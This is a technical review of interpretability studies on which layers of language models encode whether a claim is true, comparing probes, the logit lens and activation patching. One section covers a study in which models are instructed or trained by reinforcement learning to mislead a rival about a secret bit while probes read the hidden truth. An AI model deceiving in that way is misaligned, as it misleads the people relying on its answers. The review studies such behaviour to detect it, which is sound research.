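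This setup has no proposed answer for the model to judge, so a probe can succeed merely by detecting that a question is difficult.

Ghosh and colleagues registered their hypothesis and analysis in advance. They planned to test five depths, from 0 to 100% in steps of 25, and to count the first depth with an AUROC of at least 0.65 as the onset. Reasoning questions had onsets 13.6 percentage points deeper than retrieval questions. They shuffled the labels "retrieval" and "reasoning" among the results to test how easily chance could produce such a gap, and got p = 0.052. Without two GSM8K results at 75% depth, the gap shrank to 6.1 points.

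After seeing this, they ran a finer sweep of 21 depths and required two consecutive scores above the threshold. The mean onset was 6.8% for retrieval and 28.1% for reasoning, a gap of 21.3 points (p = 0.004). The original grid had no depths between 0 and 25%, so it could not detect the many onsets at 5%. But they chose the finer grid after the first result proved fragile, so the second p-value is weaker evidence than it looks.

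Differences between the question sets are more revealing than the averages:

| Questions | Onset in each model, % depth | Bag-of-words baseline, AUROC | Best probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, well-known entities | 5, 5, 5 | 0.79–0.88 | 0.88–0.94 |
| PopQA, obscure entities | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.79–0.89 | 0.86–0.94 |
| SimpleQA | 5, 5, 15, 15 | 0.67–0.80 | 0.78–0.85 |
| GSM8K | 30, 40, 60, 60 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.68–0.75 |
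| MATH, easy | 5, 5, 40, 45, 50 | 0.59–0.72 | 0.73–0.88 |
| MATH, hard | 5, 5, 5, 15 | 0.65–0.74 | 0.80–0.88 |

The bag-of-words baseline is a classifier that uses only the words in a question, giving rare words more weight, and has no access to the model. It matched or beat the probe at the onset layer in 9 of the 11 retrieval results. A probe at layer 1 or 2 may therefore be detecting only that some kinds of question are harder than others, rather than that the model has retrieved the fact.

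The onset is more closely related to this baseline than to the type of question. Of the 18 results in which the baseline scores at least 0.65, 16 have an onset at 15% depth or earlier, and five of those 16 are for maths. Of the six results with a lower baseline score, five have an onset at 30% or later. The sixth has an onset at 15%, but it rests on fewer than 30 held-out questions, and Ghosh and colleagues treat it as noise. The onsets for the hard MATH problems are nearly as early as those for facts, although they should be the latest if depth reflected the number of reasoning steps.

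GSM8K is the strongest evidence for the second view, because wording predicts little there and the probe beats the baseline in all four models. But the probe's scores on it are low. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the probe crosses the 0.65 threshold at 60% depth and never gets above 0.68, so there would be no onset with a threshold of 0.70. With about 100 held-out questions, the sampling error on each score is around 0.05. Leaving out GSM8K reduces the overall gap to 12.6 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 25.8.

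### A conclusion that no single ingredient gives away

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) controls much better for shortcuts. It uses a game in which a model should tell an ally the value of a secret bit (0 or 1) and mislead a rival. In one version, the prompt states the bit. In another, the model has to infer it from two quantities and a rule. For example, the prompt might put 74 items in queue P and 21 in queue Q, and set the bit to 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so the bit is 0.

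One number is always high and the other low, and the rule can point either way, which gives four combinations:

| First number is the larger ($s$) | Rule ($r$) | Bit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (1) | "more than" (1) | 1 |
| Yes (1) | "fewer than" (0) | 0 |
| No (0) | "more than" (1) | 0 |
| No (0) | "fewer than" (0) | 1 |

The bit is 1 exactly when $s$ and $r$ match, so neither alone helps to predict it. This is an exclusive-or problem, up to the choice of which value to call 1. A linear probe given only $s$ and $r$ would fail because each has the same total over the two rows where the bit is 1 as over the two rows where it is 0. A linear probe fails for the same reason in the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues before normalisation.

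In Gemma-2-9B, separate probes recover both ingredients of the inferred bit perfectly at layers 8 and 16. The probe for the bit itself scores 0.44 and 0.53 at those layers, about chance, and 1.00 by layer 24. Jayabahu sampled layers up to eight apart, so the change could fall anywhere between 16 and 24. When the prompt states the bit, a probe recovers it perfectly by layer 4.

This rules out the possibility that the late probe is copying a word from the prompt or adding up two obvious features. It doesn't show that the information was missing earlier, since a small neural network trained on layer 8 could combine the two pieces of information itself. By layer 24, the combined result appears in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

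The contrast between layers 4 and 24 exaggerates the difference between recall and inference. The two curves come from different models. The model with the stated bit had been trained by reinforcement learning to deceive rivals, while the other was only instructed to do so. The model can also copy a stated bit from the prompt, without recalling anything from its weights. Layer 24 of 42 is at 57% depth, within the range where the studies of recalled facts also found their best signals.

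Jayabahu also ran a control on the same base model, again prepared only with instructions, that always used the rule "more than". The probe then reads the bit perfectly at layer 8, where it was at chance before. There is no obvious reason for the model to process these prompts differently, because the main experiment contains the same kind of prompt. But the probe can now succeed by detecting which number is larger. When Jayabahu tested it on prompts with the opposite rule, it ranked the cases exactly the wrong way round at layers 16 and 20.

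So the choice of examples alone can move an onset by 16 layers. Only the probe trained with both rules shows the layer at which the model has combined the ingredients. Early onsets for recalled claims could also depend on the choice of examples, if their datasets allow a comparable shortcut.

Even that probe depends partly on the wording it was trained on. Jayabahu trained it on two of the four prompt templates and tested it on the other two, which have different topics and variable names. At layer 24, its AUROC was 0.22 lower on the other two templates than on new examples of the training templates. At layer 28, the difference was under 0.02. So a form of the result that carries over to new wording seems to become available slightly later than the first perfect score suggests.

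The pattern also appears in Qwen2.5-14B, where the probe scores 1.00 on the inferred bit from layer 32 of 48. The results are weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the final-layer scores were 0.87 and 0.96 in two runs. In those runs the model told allies the truth only about half the time, no better than guessing, yet the probe could still recover most of the answer. So a model's failure to report a conclusion doesn't show that the conclusion is missing from its hidden states.

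### Order and depth

In all three studies, results that need more steps tend to become readable later. But the studies measure the timing of different events, so they agree less than they appear to. Ghosh and colleagues report a mean reasoning onset at 28% depth. At 38% depth, Jayabahu's inferred bit is still at chance, and the probe for single sums in Llama-3.1-8B is at about 0.65. The models differ, but an obvious explanation for the gap is that a probe can predict disagreement between answers even when it can't predict the answers themselves.

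Poulis and colleagues compare recalled and inferred claims using the same label, model and token position, but the two sets of statements differ in many other ways. Jayabahu removes the simplest shortcuts but includes no recalled claims. Together, these studies are strong evidence that a linear probe can't read some conclusions until the model has combined several pieces of information, which can happen well after the pieces themselves are readable. They don't establish how many more layers inference takes than recall.

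Other evidence suggests that more steps don't always require deeper layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) studies questions that chain several facts together, such as where a film's director was born, and decodes the entity at each step from the model's hidden states. For three-step questions that a Llama 3 model answered correctly, the final answer became decodable at the last token around layer 5 on average, while the intermediate entities took until layers 15 and 18. A strict sequence of lookups would produce the opposite order, though some of the correct answers may be ones the model could guess from the question.

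Some models may not complete such chains internally at all. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on two-step questions about birth years, which they had to answer without written reasoning. Most scored near chance. Some ability began to appear only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, and it mostly vanished when 500 tokens of other text came in between. So a weak or late probe result in a small model may reflect a limited ability to combine facts, and a larger model could give a different curve.

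### Larger models and reasoning models

Several other studies test parts of the comparison. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication, though its models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues gave Llama, Qwen and OLMo models multiple-choice questions and trained probes to predict the correct option before the model answered. For two sets of mostly factual questions, the probes' accuracy rose through the middle and late layers in all three models.

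For logic and maths questions, the probes in Llama and OLMo did only slightly better than always choosing the most common option. Their best accuracies were between 0.29 and 0.34, against baselines of 0.24 and 0.28. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes rose above chance from about layer 20 of 28 and peaked at 0.46 for logic and 0.35 for maths. The Qwen result looks like a delay, but the other two models mainly show a weak signal.

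Wang and colleagues also swapped the prompt formats between the two kinds of question, and the factual questions kept their advantage, so the format does not explain that advantage. But wrong options in the reasoning sets may resemble the correct ones more closely, which would make them harder for a probe to tell apart at any layer.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) provide a better check on the early retrieval signal in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. The second model's hidden states capture much more about a question's difficulty than a list of words does. They scored the probes only on questions that only one of the two models got right, so that the second model's success could not serve as a proxy for the first's.

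On factual questions, a model's own states gave the probes an advantage of about 5%, which appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew with depth. On maths questions, they gave no consistent advantage at any layer. Qwen-3-32B showed the same trends. The probes therefore detect something specific to the model when the question is factual, such as whether it has found the answer in its weights. For maths, they seem to detect how difficult the question is, and the layer at which they start to work may have nothing to do with when the model solves it.

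*No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) extends the recall half of the comparison to Llama-3.3-70B. In all six models tested, the signal for whether the model would answer a trivia question correctly levelled off around the middle layers. A probe trained on trivia did not predict success on GSM8K, even in the largest model. This suggests that trivia and GSM8K questions differ in larger models too, but it doesn't show that the signal for one appears later than the signal for the other.

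Evidence from interventions points against this view. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked models either whether a conclusion followed from two premises or whether it was true in the real world. The first task requires inference and the second mainly recall. For each task, they added or subtracted a difference-of-averages direction to try to reverse the model's answer.

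In Qwen2.5-32B, both directions had almost no effect in early layers and reversed nearly every answer in late layers, and their effects peaked at similar depths. These results gave no sign that the model used a recalled truth value earlier than an inferred one. But Bertolazzi and colleagues derived the directions at the last token before the answer. The two truth values could have formed at other tokens, at different depths, and reached that token together.

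The result also depends on how researchers define reasoning. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) trained probes to choose the correct answer in six common benchmarks, covering science questions, common sense and the continuation of everyday stories. These tasks count as reasoning in that study, but the best single layer in Llama-3.1-8B was always between 13 and 16 of 32, near the middle of the model. Many of the questions may depend more on knowledge than on a chain of intermediate results.

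Reasoning models complicate the comparison because they can spread the work over many forward passes. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026), changes in hidden states separate correct from incorrect solutions most clearly near the end of the written reasoning and in higher layers. A comparable model without reasoning training shows no such concentration.

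*Reasoning Theater* (2026) finds that probes can often recover the final answer well before the written reasoning ends, in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. But in the larger models, results vary erratically between layers, and most probes for the 14-billion-parameter model fail, possibly because training them is unstable. For these models, the token at which probes can first read a conclusion may matter more than the layer. By the time the final answer appears, the model may only need to copy the result from its earlier text.

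### What a matched test would hold constant

A fair test would give recalled and inferred claims to one model, prepared in one way, and read the same token at every layer. The claims would share a format and a length, and the probes would all be trained to predict whether the claim is true. One possible pair is "7 × 8 = 56.", which a model can probably recall from its weights, and "17 × 18 = 306.", which it is more likely to have to calculate. The two statements have the same number of tokens in models that represent each number up to 999 as a single token.

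The numbers would still differ in size and familiarity, so researchers would need to check how the model handles each product. They could keep only claims that the model judges correctly, and intervene to test whether it retrieves the result or computes it from parts. False answers should also have the correct last digit. A bag-of-words classifier and a probe on another model's states would show how much of the score comes from the question alone.

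*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that when models recalled a fact correctly, answers spanning several tokens needed more layers than single-token answers. A comparison between one-token country names and longer numerical results could therefore show a gap caused by answer length rather than inference.

Finally, the test should compare whole curves of probe accuracy across layers. Besides the usual onset, one could measure the layer at which each probe reaches half of its eventual gain over chance. If inference causes a delay, the curves for recalled and calculated products should end at similar heights, with the calculated ones rising several layers later. If both start rising at the same layer and the calculated ones end lower, the model's signal for inferred claims is weaker but not necessarily later.

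## The view that no single layer settles the matter

On the third view, a truth value builds up through many small changes, and the layer at which it seems to appear depends mostly on how it is measured. The first two views disagree about which layers compute the truth value, but both assume that particular layers do.

The residual stream makes this plausible. Let $u^{(k)}$ be everything that layer $k$ adds to the hidden state. A probe with direction $w$ then gives the state after layer $\ell$ a score that is itself a running sum:

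$$w \cdot h^{(\ell)} = w \cdot h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} w \cdot u^{(k)}$$

Suppose that for a true claim, each of layers 10 to 19 adds 0.3 to this score and the other layers add nothing. A researcher who sets the threshold at 1.0 finds the onset at layer 13, and one who sets it at 2.0 finds it at layer 16, even though both layers add the same amount as the layers next to them.

In real models, the useful truth direction also changes with depth. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026), a study of circular statements, fits a separate direction at every layer because a direction from one layer may fail at others. This change makes the encoding even harder to assign to a single layer.

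### Forcing a model to give both answers

Marín (2026) makes the most direct case for this view in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*. Marín wrote 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. In many of them, a superficial cue favours the incorrect one. For example, someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to drive or walk to a car wash 100 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there.

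Each model processed each question three times, once with the correct answer appended, once with the incorrect answer appended, and once with nothing appended. Subtracting the state without an answer from each of the other two gives a displacement vector for each answer. In six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the average lengths of the two displacements were within 5.5% of each other at the four depths reported. Their directions diverged, however, as the cosine of the angle between them fell from 1.00 at the input to between 0.65 and 0.80 at intermediate depths (about 37 to 49 degrees).

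Marín then trained a probe at each layer to tell the two runs apart, and used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the two answers:

$$\kappa = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{correct}) + p(\text{incorrect})}$$

A value of 0.5 means no preference. The two instruments give very different dates:

| Model | Depth of best probe | Accuracy there | Depth of lowest κ, incorrect run | Lowest κ, incorrect run | Final κ, correct run |
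|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 35% | 0.85 | 85% | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 0.82 | 91% | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 0.78 | 93% | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 0.78 | 100% | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 21% | 0.79 | 88% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41% | 0.74 | 87% | 0.25 | 0.82 |

In every model, the layer with the best probe and the layer with the most lopsided preference are at least 44 percentage points of depth apart. A claim is therefore settled in the first half of the layers if "settled" means that a probe can read the answer, but near the end if it means that the model has committed to one.

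The lens probably exaggerates this gap, because it works poorly on earlier layers and can fail to detect a preference until many layers after it forms. In addition, Marín compares the peaks of the curves, which come later than their onsets.

It is also unclear what the preference means. In the incorrect run, a κ of 0.08 means that, despite the title, the model gives the wrong answer 11.5 times the probability of the right one. The wrong answer is also the one Marín forced the model to carry. Marín acknowledges that the model may simply be conforming to the forced token, and proposes a control run with an unrelated token to test this.

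The correct runs fit that explanation, since they also end with a preference for the answer they contain. Marín emphasises that the preference in the incorrect run is especially strong. In LLaMA-2 13B, the odds are 11.5 to 1 for the wrong answer at the end of the incorrect run and 3.3 to 1 for the right answer at the end of the correct run. But in the two other models, the preference is stronger in the correct run, at 13.3 to 1 against 11.5 to 1 in Gemma 2 2B and 4.6 to 1 against 3.0 to 1 in Llama 3.2 1B. A model that tends to repeat whatever it has just read could produce most of this pattern.

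### A null result from patching

Marín also copied the state from the correct run into the incorrect run, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the correct answer's logit this restored, with 1 as full recovery. In LLaMA-2 13B, the average was about zero at every depth. In Mistral 7B, it was 0.21 in the middle layers and 0.16 in the late ones, with a standard deviation of almost 1. No layer reliably restored the correct answer, which Marín considers consistent with a process distributed over many layers.

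This result is hard to reconcile with the method. Even if all layers contributed equally, a late state would include most of their contributions, so copying it should restore most of the answer. If the runs differ only in a single answer token, as Marín describes, copying the state at that token should give a score of 1 at any layer. The states at the question tokens are identical in both runs, so no state in the layers after the patch would still differ from the correct run.

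Unlike the other two models, StableLM-2 1.6B had a recovery score of about 1 at every layer. Marín attributed this to a software fault and excluded the model, partly because a valid patch at the first layer supposedly can't restore the answer. There may well be a fault, since the average score reached 1.38 on some questions and a full copy can't score above 1. But the near-zero scores in the other two models are at least as suspicious, and could mean that the patch was applied at the wrong token.

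The cosine of 1.00 at the input raises a similar doubt, because "Drive" and "Walk" have different input vectors. That value would make sense if Marín read both states at a token that the two runs share. The sample answers in the appendix are whole sentences ending in a full stop, although the method calls for single tokens. The patching result is therefore weak evidence for the third view, regardless of what a sound null result would prove.

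*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) provides some causal evidence from larger models. The lens probability of the answer was close to chance in early layers, rose through the middle layers, and often rose sharply near the end. Removing the direction associated with the answer at one of four depths changed whether a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model was correct in up to 55% of cases on one set of logic questions. The effect clearly peaked in late layers, but it varied between tasks, so the paper explicitly avoids claiming as a general rule that late layers determine the answer.

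### Reading the whole path

If a judgement builds up over many layers, a classifier that reads all of them should do better than a probe on one. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Trajectory*. They appended candidate answers to questions, one at a time, and trained a classifier to predict whether each candidate was correct. Its input is the change in the hidden state from one layer to the next, at every token $t$ and layer $\ell$:

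$$d_{t,\ell} = h_t^{(\ell+1)} - h_t^{(\ell)}$$

A question and answer totaling 50 tokens yield 1,600 of these vectors in a 32-layer model. A small recurrent network called an LSTM processes them in order, taking all the layers at the first token, then all the layers at the second, and so on. It keeps a running memory and uses it to calculate the probability that the answer is correct. Using the changes between layers instead of the states removes whatever stays constant, such as much of the information about which word the token is.

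None of the simpler measures Damirchi and colleagues tried consistently separated correct from incorrect answers across datasets. These measures were the size of each change, how fast that size changed, how sharply the path turned and how long the path was.

They then trained the LSTM on one dataset at a time and tested it on others, using Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on the middle layer's state at the final token. For all eight training sets, the LSTM had the higher average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, with gains between 0.8 and 11.7 percentage points. The advantage is very uneven between tasks, however. Averaging the published accuracies over the training sets gives these differences for each test set:

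| Test set | Task | LSTM minus probe, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | Choosing the ending of a short story | +24 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | +20 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | +12 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | +4 |
| CosmosQA | Common-sense questions about a passage | 0 |
| OpenBookQA | Science questions with a relevant fact supplied | −1 |
| SocialIQA | Social situations | −1 |
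| HellaSwag | Continuing a description of an everyday activity | −3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | −6 |

The biggest gain comes from story endings, where "correct" means plausible rather than true. Strangely, an LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge reached 97% on BoolQ, while one trained on BoolQ itself reached only 85%. On CommonsenseQA, a test of fairly simple knowledge, the single-layer probe was better for six of the seven other training sets.

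A poor choice of layer for the probe does not explain the gains. Damirchi and colleagues tried 16 layers for three of the training sets, and the best one improved the probe's average accuracy by at most 2.1 points over the middle layer. They say the best layer varies between datasets, but it was either the 13th or the 15th from the top.

The most relevant results come from versions of the classifier that read only part of the path. These are the average accuracies on unfamiliar datasets, in per cent:

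| What the classifier reads | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe: middle layer, final token | 70.5 | 71.0 |
| LSTM: middle layer, all tokens | 70.4 | 70.8 |
| LSTM: all layers, final token | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| LSTM: all layers, all tokens | 79.3 | 76.3 |
| Network that ignores order: all layers, all tokens | 73.2 | 72.8 |

Reading every layer at one token improves on the probe by 3 to 5 points, but reading every token at one layer does no better than the probe. This is probably the best evidence that useful information about correctness is spread across layers. The last row shows that the order of the changes also matters.

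But the comparison puts the single-layer LSTM at a disadvantage, because its input is only what one layer adds, not what earlier layers have accumulated. The LSTM that reads all layers can add up the changes and recover almost the whole final state. A classifier may also benefit from many layers even if the model settles whether a claim is true in just one. If that happened in layer 14 and the changes made by later layers depended on the result, those changes would also contain information about it.

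The method beat the probe by even more in Qwen2.5-14B, by 9 to 17 points, though on only four datasets. It also transferred better from one set of toxic text to another in all four models tested. But it is limited for studying timing because it gives one result for the whole path. Damirchi and colleagues leave it to future work to find where the path of a wrong answer departs from that of a right one.

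### Time to decision and change of mind

Hu and colleagues keep the layers separate and follow the contest between two answers with the logit lens. At each layer, they calculate the log-odds of the correct answer:

$$\Delta_\ell = \log p^{(\ell)}(\text{correct}) - \log p^{(\ell)}(\text{incorrect})$$

A positive value means that the lens favours the correct answer. The *time to decision* is the first layer from which this preference lasts to the end:

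$$\text{TTD} = \min\{\ell : \Delta_k \geq 0 \text{ for all } k \geq \ell\}$$

If the last layer favours the wrong answer, the time to decision is the number of layers, $L$. (The formula in the paper has a maximum in place of the minimum, which would return $L$ for every question.) The *change of mind* measures how far the model retreats from its strongest preference for the wrong answer. With $m$ as the lowest value of $\Delta_\ell$,

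$$\text{CoM} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m \geq 0 \\ \min(0, \Delta_L) - m & \text{if } m < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here are invented log-odds for three questions about capitals in an eight-layer model, where the wrong answers are Chicago, Philadelphia and Marseille:

| Correct answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | TTD | CoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springfield | 0.2 | −0.5 | −1.4 | −2.1 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 6 | 2.1 |
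| Harrisburg | −0.2 | −0.9 | −1.6 | −2.1 | −1.9 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −0.8 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Paris | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 1 | 0 |

For Illinois, Chicago's lead over Springfield is largest at layer 4, where Chicago is about eight times as probable. Springfield is more probable from layer 6 onward, and its brief lead at layer 1 does not count. For Pennsylvania, Harrisburg is never the more probable answer, yet the example still gets a time to decision of 8 and a change of mind of 1.3. The terms "time to decision" and "change of mind" therefore should not be taken literally when the final answer is wrong.

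Hu and colleagues applied both measures to 18 language models with between 124 million and 405 billion parameters. In 42 of their 62 questions about capitals, the wrong option was the country's or state's largest city, which people often mistake for the capital. On these questions, the models generally took more layers to settle on an answer and switched between the two options more than on the other 20. This was true whether or not the prompt named the two options.

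The syllogism task was to judge whether a conclusion followed from two premises. In 48 of the 192 syllogisms, the logical answer conflicted with what people believe about the world. Those took longer to decide, but did not show the larger shift from one answer to the other. The conflict seems to delay the preference for the logical answer without first producing a stronger preference for the believable one.

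Model size had a large effect. When recalling capitals that compete with a larger city, GPT-2, the smallest model, favoured the larger city throughout. OLMo-2 13B favoured the larger city in intermediate layers and the capital later, while Llama-3.1 405B favoured the capital throughout. Over all tasks, mid-sized models tended to switch answers between layers most. The largest models settled on an answer earliest, and conflicting cues delayed them less. Some of this trend may reflect accuracy more than speed, because a wrong final answer is automatically assigned the latest possible decision time.

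These results support the third view in one respect, because the layer of decision varies with the question even within one model. They can't show whether the decision is gradual, because the time-to-decision measure assigns a layer to every curve, smooth or abrupt. A tiny dip below zero near the end can also move that layer by many layers. Hu and colleagues mainly want to know whether such measures help predict human accuracy and response times, which the measures could do without a sharp decision.

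### Recalling a fact and judging whether one can

The search for a single layer could also fail because a model performs two tasks at different depths. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5 models whether they could answer factual questions correctly. They located this judgement with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They corrupted the subject of the question, restored the original hidden states one layer at a time, and measured how much each restoration recovered the model's original "yes" or "no".

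The effect peaked about two-thirds of the way through the layers in models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Earlier causal tracing had placed factual recall about one-third of the way through. Fu and colleagues conclude that a model's judgement of whether it knows a fact is a separate step from recalling it.

The difference in depth is weaker evidence than it looks, because the early and late effects come from different tokens. States over the question mattered mainly in the early and middle layers, much as in factual recall. The late effect came from the tokens after the question, where the model prepares its reply. It may therefore reflect the choice of the word "yes" or "no", like the late group of states that Marks and Tegmark found at the end of their prompts. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the late effect appeared whether the judgement was right or wrong, though Fu and colleagues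 show only a few examples of each.

The comparison figure also depends on experimental choices. Zhang and Nanda found a peak one-third of the way up GPT-2 XL too, but the peak depended on how they corrupted the prompt. Fu and colleagues warn that the locations depend on the prompt, token positions and intervention.

Their training experiments are better evidence for two steps. When they taught seven models new facts, accuracy improved in all of them, but six models became worse at judging which questions they could answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while the AUROC of the judgement fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to chance. Training only the judgement improved it in every model and changed accuracy by at most 3 percentage points in models with at least 1.5 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, learning facts mostly changed the weights of early and middle layers, while learning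 to judge mostly changed those of late layers.

A model can therefore store more knowledge without getting better at detecting whether it can answer a question. Checking whether a claim in the input is true is a different task, but it might be split into separate steps in a similar way. If so, it would be a mistake to look for one layer, though each step could still happen in a fairly definite place rather than being spread evenly over all the layers.

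### Sharp onsets in gradual processes

A process can also take many layers and still have a useful onset. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) gave four models 2,256 factual questions with recurring answers, such as the country a person is a citizen of. At every layer, Rana averaged the states of all questions to which the model gave the same answer, then checked how often a new question's state was closest to the average for its own answer.

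In Llama-3.1-8B, this share jumped from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15, and later reached 94%. The other models showed a similar single-layer jump at 62% to 71% of their depth. But the states for each answer kept drawing closer together, relative to the distance between answers, for about ten more layers. Someone who measured only this clustering could reasonably call the process gradual, though layer 15 or a slightly later one would still be a reasonable layer to read.

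Interventions also correct far more answers after the jump. Rana took questions that the models had answered wrongly and shifted each state by the difference between the average state for the right answer and the average state for the wrong one. Before the jump, this corrected at most 1% of the answers. At 90% depth, it corrected between 83% and 97%, while random shifts of the same length corrected 2% to 4%. In the smallest model, even much larger shifts before the jump corrected no more than 4%.

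However, all these readings come from the last token of the prompt. Rana suggests, but has not tested, that the answer may reach that token only at the jump. If so, the sharp onset would mark when the answer arrives there, and the model could have worked it out more gradually at earlier tokens.

Multiple-choice questions show a similar pattern. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) used the logit lens to track how four models ranked the option letters across layers. On one set of common-sense questions, accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 24% to 63% at layer 18 of 32, then more slowly to 80% by the end. They call the layer where the rank of the model's eventual answer improves most the decision layer. Every curve has such a layer, so the evidence is the size of the jump. The decision layer also moved to 23 on a set of graduate-level questions. Choosing a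 letter is a late step, and the model may have judged the options several layers earlier.

Even a sound null result from single-layer interventions would leave a localised mechanism possible. Marín accepts this and suggests patching several consecutive layers at once. A more specific test would remove only what a layer adds. In the invented case with ten equal contributions of 0.3, removing one layer's contribution lowers the final score from 3.0 to 2.7, and removing five lowers it to 1.5. Suppose instead that a single layer supplies the whole 3.0, and that a backup layer takes over if the first one fails. Removing either layer's contribution alone changes nothing, but removing both brings the score to zero. Testing one layer at a time would therefore show little or no effect in both cases, even though a single layer supplies the whole score in the second.

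## Whether the early signal is truth or a surface cue

In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe separates true from false plain claims about cities almost perfectly from layer 4 of 32, far earlier than the middle layers where the first view places the judgement. Either the model has already assessed the claims by then, or the probe is detecting a surface cue, a feature of the wording that correlates with truth.

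One possible surface cue is how often two names occur together in text. "Paris" appears with "France" more often than with "Poland", so a probe that detects familiar pairs would correctly label "The city of Paris is in France" as true. It would also label "The city of Paris is not in France" as true, because that sentence contains the same pair.

### The negation test

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, ran this test on LLaMA 30B. They trained small neural networks to classify plain statements on several topics from the hidden state over the last word, then tested them on statements containing a negation. In a second round, they added the plain versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negated statements from another topic. These are the accuracies in per cent, where guessing gives about 50:

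| Layer (of 60) | Plain facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, second round | Plain company claims | Negated company claims | Negated company claims, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81 | 37 | 60 | 74 | 43 | 60 |
| 56 | 82 | 37 | 57 | 77 | 46 | 63 |
| 60 | 83 | 41 | 53 | 72 | 56 | 57 |

Five of the six first-round scores on negated statements are below 50%, so the probes tended to get them backwards. More training helped only a little. All three layers are near the top of the model, so probing a deep layer isn't enough to avoid surface cues.

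### Why the score inverts

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the reversal by splitting the truth signal into two directions. They approximate the hidden state over a statement's full stop as

$$\hat{a} = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average state for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for one with "not". The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-dependent direction $t_P$ points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones.

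Both directions were estimated at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B from several topics and tested on a held-out topic. The general direction classified affirmative and negated statements well. The polarity-dependent direction also classified affirmative statements well but got nearly all the negated ones wrong.

For city claims, the product $\tau p$ indicates whether the city and country belong together, regardless of what the sentence asserts about them. It is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both versions with Poland. In claims without negation, $p$ is always +1, so $\tau p$ equals $\tau$. A probe trained only on those claims cannot separate the two directions and learns a mixture of them.

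Poulis and colleagues measured how much truth-related variance two directions, one general and one polarity-dependent, explain at different depths in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explains about 0.38 of the variance and the general direction about 0.10. At layer 12, each explains about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explains more than the polarity-dependent one, whose share is falling.

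These fractions are enough to work through an example. Suppose that the two directions are at right angles and that the probe points along their sum. Up to a constant factor, its score is then $\tau(v_G + p\,v_P)$, where $v_G$ and $v_P$ are the two fractions:

| Claim | $\tau$ | $p$ | Score at layer 7 | Score at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1 | 0.10 + 0.38 = 0.48 | 0.66 |
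| Paris is in Poland (false) | −1 | +1 | −0.10 − 0.38 = −0.48 | −0.66 |
| Paris is not in Poland (true) | +1 | −1 | 0.10 − 0.38 = −0.28 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | −1 | −0.10 + 0.38 = 0.28 | 0 |

At layer 7, the true negated claim scores lower than the false one. If all negated claims behaved like these two, the AUROC would be exactly 0. Poulis and colleagues found an AUROC close to 0 at layers 4 to 10 when they tested their probe for plain city claims on negated ones. The probe classified negated claims well only from the middle layers on. It is a logistic regression, so its scores would differ from those in the table, but the sign would flip for the same reason.

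The example also shows how a gradual change can look abrupt. As $v_G$ rises and $v_P$ falls, the AUROC on negated claims jumps from 0 to 1 where they cross, though somewhat less sharply in noisy data. The jump is therefore not evidence that the model suddenly computes whether a claim is true at one layer.

### What an inverted score does not show

The general direction already explains about a tenth of the truth-related variance at layer 7, so the evidence doesn't quite support Poulis and colleagues' conclusion that the model has not computed the truth direction in the early layers. The inverted score shows which features the city probe uses, but other features of the same state might still indicate whether the claim is true.

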